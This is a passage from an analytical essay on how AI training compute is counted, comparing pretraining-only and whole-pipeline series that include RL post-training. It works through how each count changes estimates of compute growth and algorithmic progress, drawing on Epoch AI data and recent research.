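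Another analysis that Sevilla and colleagues discuss extended OpenAI's data to 2020 and concluded that growth had stalled. It found that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, released almost three years earlier. But nearly all of AlphaGo Zero's compute was probably self-play, while GPT-3's was pretraining, so the comparison is weak evidence of how fast either kind of training was growing.

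In 2024, Epoch AI left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero when it estimated recent growth in compute among frontier models. It called them "non-central examples of modern machine learning" because they relied on intensive RL and used most of their compute to simulate games. Frontier compute grew 4.2-fold a year after 2018 without the two systems, but only 3.3-fold with them, because they raised the trend line just before the period began. Over six years, that difference in growth rates compounds to a factor of more than four.

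The exclusion was reasonable for a series meant to describe ordinary training, but it would be harder to justify on the same grounds today, because developers now use intensive RL to make most leading language models. Generation still takes a smaller share of the compute than it did for AlphaGo Zero, and it exceeds half of RL compute only if the developer discards more than two-thirds of the rollouts.

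| Series | Coverage | Growth per year | Treatment of AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Well-known large systems, 2012–2018 | About 10-fold | Included, apparently with self-play |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Milestone systems, 2010–2022 | About 4-fold | Included, except in one version of the record-setters |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Top 10 by compute, 2018–2024 | 4.2-fold, or 3.3-fold with AlphaGo | Left out of the preferred estimate |
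| Epoch AI, 2026 | Top 5 language models since 2020 | 5-fold | Outside the series |

The current series avoids the problem by covering only language models. OpenAI originally counted RL compute, so an analyst who leaves it out of the series now would be applying a narrower definition than the early data used.

### What a rising post-training ratio adds to the growth rate

The effect on the growth rate depends on how much the post-training ratio, r, changes and on how many years the change covers:

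whole-pipeline growth = pretraining growth × ((1 + r at the end) ÷ (1 + r at the start))^(1/years)

If r rises from 0.01 to 1, the total gains a factor of 2 ÷ 1.01, or 1.98, on pretraining. Over six years, that turns fivefold annual growth into:

5 × 1.98^(1/6) = 5.6

Over two years, it turns threefold growth into:

3 × 1.98^(1/2) = 4.2

The next table gives other values of r at the end of the period. All rows start from 0.01.

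| r at the end | Six years, pretraining growing 5-fold a year | Two years, pretraining growing 3-fold a year | Final gap between the lines, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.1-fold | 3.1-fold | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 5.3-fold | 3.7-fold | 0.18 |
| 1 | 5.6-fold | 4.2-fold | 0.30 |
| 3 | 6.3-fold | 6.0-fold | 0.60 |

Counting post-training compute as well would push the growth rate over six years above the top of Epoch AI's interval only if frontier developers now used about twice as much compute for post-training as for pretraining (r ≈ 2). Below that ratio, the long-run figure of fivefold a year holds under either count.

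These calculations use only the start and end of the period, but Epoch AI fits a line through many models, so the fitted rate also depends on when r rises. If models were spread evenly over six years, a sudden jump in r from 0.01 to 1 at the midpoint would raise the fitted rate to 5.9. A jump one year before the end would raise it to 5.5, because few models would come after it.

Short periods are much more sensitive to the way of counting, and analysts use them to judge whether scaling has slowed since reasoning models arrived. In the two-year example, the pretraining rate of threefold is below Epoch AI's interval of four to six, while the whole-pipeline rate of 4.2 is inside it. An analyst using the pretraining rate would therefore report a slowdown that an analyst using the whole-pipeline rate would not, even though both had correct figures for the same models.

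Once r stops changing, the two lines have the same slope. If r stays at 1, the whole-pipeline line remains 0.3 orders of magnitude higher. If compute grows fivefold per year, the pretraining-only line then reaches any given level about five months later.

### Whether missing RL explains recent points below the line

The 2024 article also tested its growth rates by projecting forward from GPT-3, which used 3e23 FLOP and came out in May 2020. The projections matched GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra fairly well. Extending them to July 2025 gives 3.6e26 FLOP at fourfold annual growth and 1.1e27 at fivefold. The recorded figure for Grok 4, 5e26, lies between the two.

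By September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the fourfold line reaches 1.8e27 FLOP and the fivefold line reaches 7.2e27. The reported hardware and duration suggest that Astra's pretraining used 6.3e26 to 8.4e26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, well below both lines. Astra would need an r of between 1.1 and 1.8 to reach the fourfold line and about 8 to 10 to reach the fivefold line.

Omitted RL could therefore account for a shortfall against fourfold growth, but probably not against fivefold growth. Other explanations are at least as plausible. If OpenAI trained in 8-bit, the operation count doubles. Another developer may have finished a larger run without disclosing it. Projecting from GPT-3 also overshoots, because GPT-3 used far more training compute than most language models of its time.

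### What happens when a series mixes the two counts

A chart can also mix pretraining-only figures for some models with whole-pipeline figures for others. Epoch AI's database does this to some extent, since operation counts cover pretraining and estimates from hardware and time can cover the whole pipeline. Suppose a developer's pretraining compute grows from 1e26 to 9e26 FLOP in two years, or threefold a year. The table shows the growth rate an analyst would calculate from each combination of entries.

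| First entry | Last entry | If r rises from 0.01 to 1 | If r is 1 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | Pretraining only | 3.0-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Whole pipeline | Whole pipeline | 4.2-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Pretraining only | Whole pipeline | 4.2-fold | 4.2-fold |
| Whole pipeline | Pretraining only | 3.0-fold | 2.1-fold |

In the last column, both consistent series give the correct threefold rate, while the mixed series give 4.2-fold and 2.1-fold. The error in a mixed series therefore remains after r stops changing, even though the two consistent series no longer differ.

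With many models, such errors partly cancel, but only if the two kinds of entry are spread evenly over the years. Open-weight models with published parameter and token counts tend to get pretraining-only figures, while closed models tend to get estimates from hardware or test scores. If closed models make up more of the top five over time, the trend line gets steeper even if training hasn't changed.

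### The largest models and the best models

Most of the best models have also used less training compute than a trend line through the largest models would suggest. In September 2025, two and a half years after GPT-4, Epoch AI noted that most of the state-of-the-art models released since GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute. That is growth of at most 1.6-fold a year. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models was growing fivefold a year, which would be a 56-fold increase over the same period.

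Epoch AI's explanation is that the models with the most compute don't necessarily perform best. Llama 4 Behemoth passed the threefold mark but didn't clearly beat rival models on benchmarks. Developers were also putting more of their compute into RL on smaller models, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5's pretraining used 1.4 times as much compute as GPT-4, and that its whole pipeline used 2.4 times as much as GPT-4. Counting post-training therefore raises the annual growth rate between the two models from about 1.2-fold to 1.4-fold, which is still far below the fivefold trend.

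The way analysts choose models hides this pattern. Epoch AI defines frontier language models as those among the five largest by compute when published, regardless of how well they perform. A strong model with a small base and a lot of RL can therefore be left out, especially if the ranking counts only pretraining compute. The series then contains mainly models with a low r, for which the two counts barely differ.

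A series that includes only record-setting models has even fewer points. If Grok 4 only matched Grok 3's pretraining compute, a pretraining-only line might have no new point between February 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 19 months later, while a whole-pipeline line would have one for Grok 4.

Epoch AI found that the growth rate stayed fairly stable when it changed how many top models it included. The 2024 article tried every cutoff from the single largest model to the top 20, and Epoch AI later compared the top 5, 10 and 15. But these tests ranked models by compute, so they cannot reveal a gap between compute and performance. A second line plotting the compute of the best-performing model at each date would show any such gap where compute figures exist.

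### What omitted compute does to estimates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress means getting better performance from the same amount of compute. Analysts often estimate it by measuring how much models improved and subtracting the part that extra compute explains. If the compute figures leave out RL, the gains from RL compute are counted as algorithmic progress, which makes the estimate too high.

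In 2025, Epoch AI measured how much OpenAI gained from turning GPT-4o into o1. It calculated how much pretraining compute an ordinary model would have needed to match o1's score, using the same kind of curve that it uses to estimate compute from benchmark scores, fitted to OpenAI's GPT models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, an ordinary model would have needed about nine times GPT-4o's pretraining compute, or 3.4e26 FLOP if GPT-4o used 3.8e25.

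If only pretraining is counted, o1 and GPT-4o used the same compute, so the entire ninefold gain looks algorithmic. Epoch AI thought the early reasoning models most likely used less than 20% more training compute than their base models. If that is right, o1's gain per operation is still at least 7.5-fold (9 ÷ 1.2), and omitting RL overstates it by at most a fifth.

The same omission would matter far more for a later model. If an analyst with pretraining-only figures found a ninefold algorithmic gain, they would report that gain whatever the value of r. With an r of 1, counting the whole pipeline would double the compute and reduce the gain to 4.5-fold. With an r of 5.7, the highest value that Cursor's statement about Composer 2.5 allows, the gain would be only 1.3-fold.

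Dividing by total compute treats an operation in RL as worth the same as one in pretraining, but developers moved compute into RL because it was worth more there at the time. The remainder from a whole-pipeline count therefore still includes the benefit of using compute at a better stage. That benefit arguably belongs in the remainder, since learning to use RL on language models was itself an algorithmic advance.

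Reasoning models also write much longer answers, and neither series counts the compute for writing them because it comes after training. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI found that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If o1's ninefold gain split the same way, each would account for about a threefold gain.

Epoch AI called these estimates highly uncertain. It had few models to fit, and the curve leaves out improvements in pretraining methods, an omission that could make the gain from reasoning look too small. The gain also varies by benchmark, and about 10% of those Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, so the figure of nine doesn't measure how much better o1 was in general.

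The error also affects annual rates. Epoch AI's analysis of training time uses an estimate of threefold algorithmic progress a year, with an interval of two to six. Suppose performance improves as if compute had grown ninefold a year, while pretraining compute grows threefold. That leaves a threefold gain to attribute to algorithmic progress. If compute for the whole pipeline actually grew 4.2-fold, the gain left over is only 2.1-fold, close to the bottom of the interval. Over six years of fivefold annual growth, the correction is smaller, from 3.0 to 2.7.

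### Whether the ratio will keep rising

The two trend lines have the same slope only while r is steady, so how much the choice between them matters in the long run depends on how r changes. After o3's release, Epoch AI expected RL compute to grow more slowly once it reached the same scale as total training compute, matching that total's growth of about fourfold a year.

This argument limits the growth of RL, but r can keep rising even as that growth slows. Suppose a developer uses 5e26 FLOP for pretraining and the same for RL, then holds pretraining constant while the total grows fourfold a year. A pretraining-only chart would show no growth, but RL would reach 3.5e27 FLOP after one year and 1.55e28 after two, raising r from 1 to 7 and then 31. RL growth would slow from sevenfold in the first year to 4.4-fold in the second, consistent with the argument.

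For r to level off, developers also have to scale up pretraining. The size of GPT-6 Astra's pretraining run suggests that OpenAI is doing so.

Time also limits r. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer would do better to start later with improved hardware and algorithms. RL takes up a larger share of that time than of the operations. If pretraining runs at 40% utilization and RL at 10% on the same cluster, an r of 1 means four months of RL for every month of pretraining. In a nine-month run, that leaves less than two months for pretraining. Developers could loosen this limit by running RL more efficiently or on additional chips.

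There is little evidence on the best ratio of pretraining to RL compute. Shen, Li and colleagues studied the question in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) using chess, where full sweeps are practical. They pretrained small language models on records of human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as chess moves, and applied RL on puzzles with known solutions. They could then compare more pretraining with more RL for the same compute budget.

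As the budget grew, the best RL share of total compute rose from 5% to 32% for their model with 20 million parameters. They also fitted a formula to their runs and used it to search 400 ways of splitting each budget. In that search, the best RL share rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million, so r rose from 0.25 to 0.39.

As the model becomes almost 14 times larger, whole-pipeline compute grows only 11% more than pretraining compute, which would barely affect a trend line. But the result comes from a single game, and the largest budget in the search, 1e21 FLOP, was about half a million times smaller than Grok 4's. The best split between pretraining and RL also depends on the goal. RL helped most when the model had one attempt at each puzzle. When it had 16 attempts and needed only one success, more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

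Shen and colleagues measured the split in operations rather than machine time, because machine time also depends on how efficiently each stage uses the hardware. A developer that pays for GPU-hours might therefore choose less RL than their formula recommends.

A newer line of research would remove the boundary between the stages. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) showed that suitable forms of RL can use the same basic objective as pretraining: making chosen text more likely. For RL, the chosen text is the model's own successful attempts. One training program can then draw on web text, curated text and rollouts together, in proportions that change during the run. Conventional training is the special case that uses one source at a time.

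Song and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch on 20 billion tokens of text, then on reasoning puzzles. In one run, they mixed curated data into the later part of pretraining, then trained on rollouts, curated data and ordinary pretraining text at once. They counted compute across pretraining, mid-training and RL, and mixed training achieved higher accuracy than separate stages for the same total.

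No date marks the end of pretraining in such a run, so an analyst cannot get a pretraining-only figure by stopping the count at a cutoff. The analyst could instead count by the source of the tokens, using 6 operations per parameter for each token of existing text and adding the compute for generation for each rollout token. But this requires a record of the mixture, and it measures a different quantity, because ordinary text used late in the run to preserve earlier abilities would count as pretraining even though it is there to support RL.

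Counting only weight updates would also miss the compute used to generate attempts, which can be more than half of the RL total. This method gives failed attempts zero weight in training. If the model solves a quarter of its puzzles and all attempts are equally long, generating four attempts takes 8 operations per parameter for each token position, and learning from the successful one takes 6.

The experiments are far from frontier scale, and it is unclear whether large developers will train this way.

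### The case for each series

Outsiders can check a pretraining-only series for any model with published parameter and token counts. The series also measures something useful. In the chess study, the error on held-out games after pretraining predicted the ranking of models after RL almost perfectly, with absolute rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.99. Researchers who want to know how strong a base model is, or how much data a developer may need, have good reason to prefer this series.

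A pretraining-only trend line can stay flat while developers increase their training compute severalfold, as in the example with constant pretraining. Supporters can reply that a clearly labelled flat line is correct, and that readers should look elsewhere for RL compute. That works for specialists, but many readers see the chart without the label and assume it covers all of training.

A whole-pipeline series measures how much computation it took to make a model, which is what most readers want to know. It matches Epoch AI's written definition of training compute and the main legal definitions, and it can include AlphaGo Zero and language models in one dataset. It would also still work if developers mixed the training stages together, because it doesn't depend on where one stage ends.

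The main objection is that developers rarely disclose r, so the series would replace a fairly solid number with a guess. But leaving out post-training assumes that r is zero, which is almost certainly wrong for recent models. Analysts can give a range instead. Sevilla and colleagues did something similar when they multiplied each estimate by a random factor between one half and two to allow for errors. For missing post-training, the factor would range from 1 to 1 plus the highest plausible r.

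Another objection is that the sum combines unlike things, because an operation in RL takes more machine time than one in pretraining and affects the model differently. That is a good reason not to use the total to measure cost or ability, but a weaker one for rejecting it as a count of operations, since pretraining figures also combine 8-bit with 16-bit arithmetic and web text with carefully selected data.

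Publishing both the pretraining-only and whole-pipeline series would let readers see when the choice between them matters. The two trend lines would be nearly parallel over six years, but over two years a slowdown might appear in only one of them. Publishing both would also prevent accidental mixing, because each figure would have to go in the column that matches what it covers.

This would mean more work for the database's staff, and most of the post-training cells would be empty or speculative. The models with good data would mostly come from developers who publish their methods, and these models may not be typical of the frontier. Publishing two headline rates could also confuse the public. For the long-run trend, one rate is enough because fivefold a year is a fair summary of either series. The second series is needed mainly for recent years and for estimates of algorithmic progress.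 Where a split isn't available, noting which stages each figure covers would take little work and would at least let analysts leave mismatched entries out of a fit.
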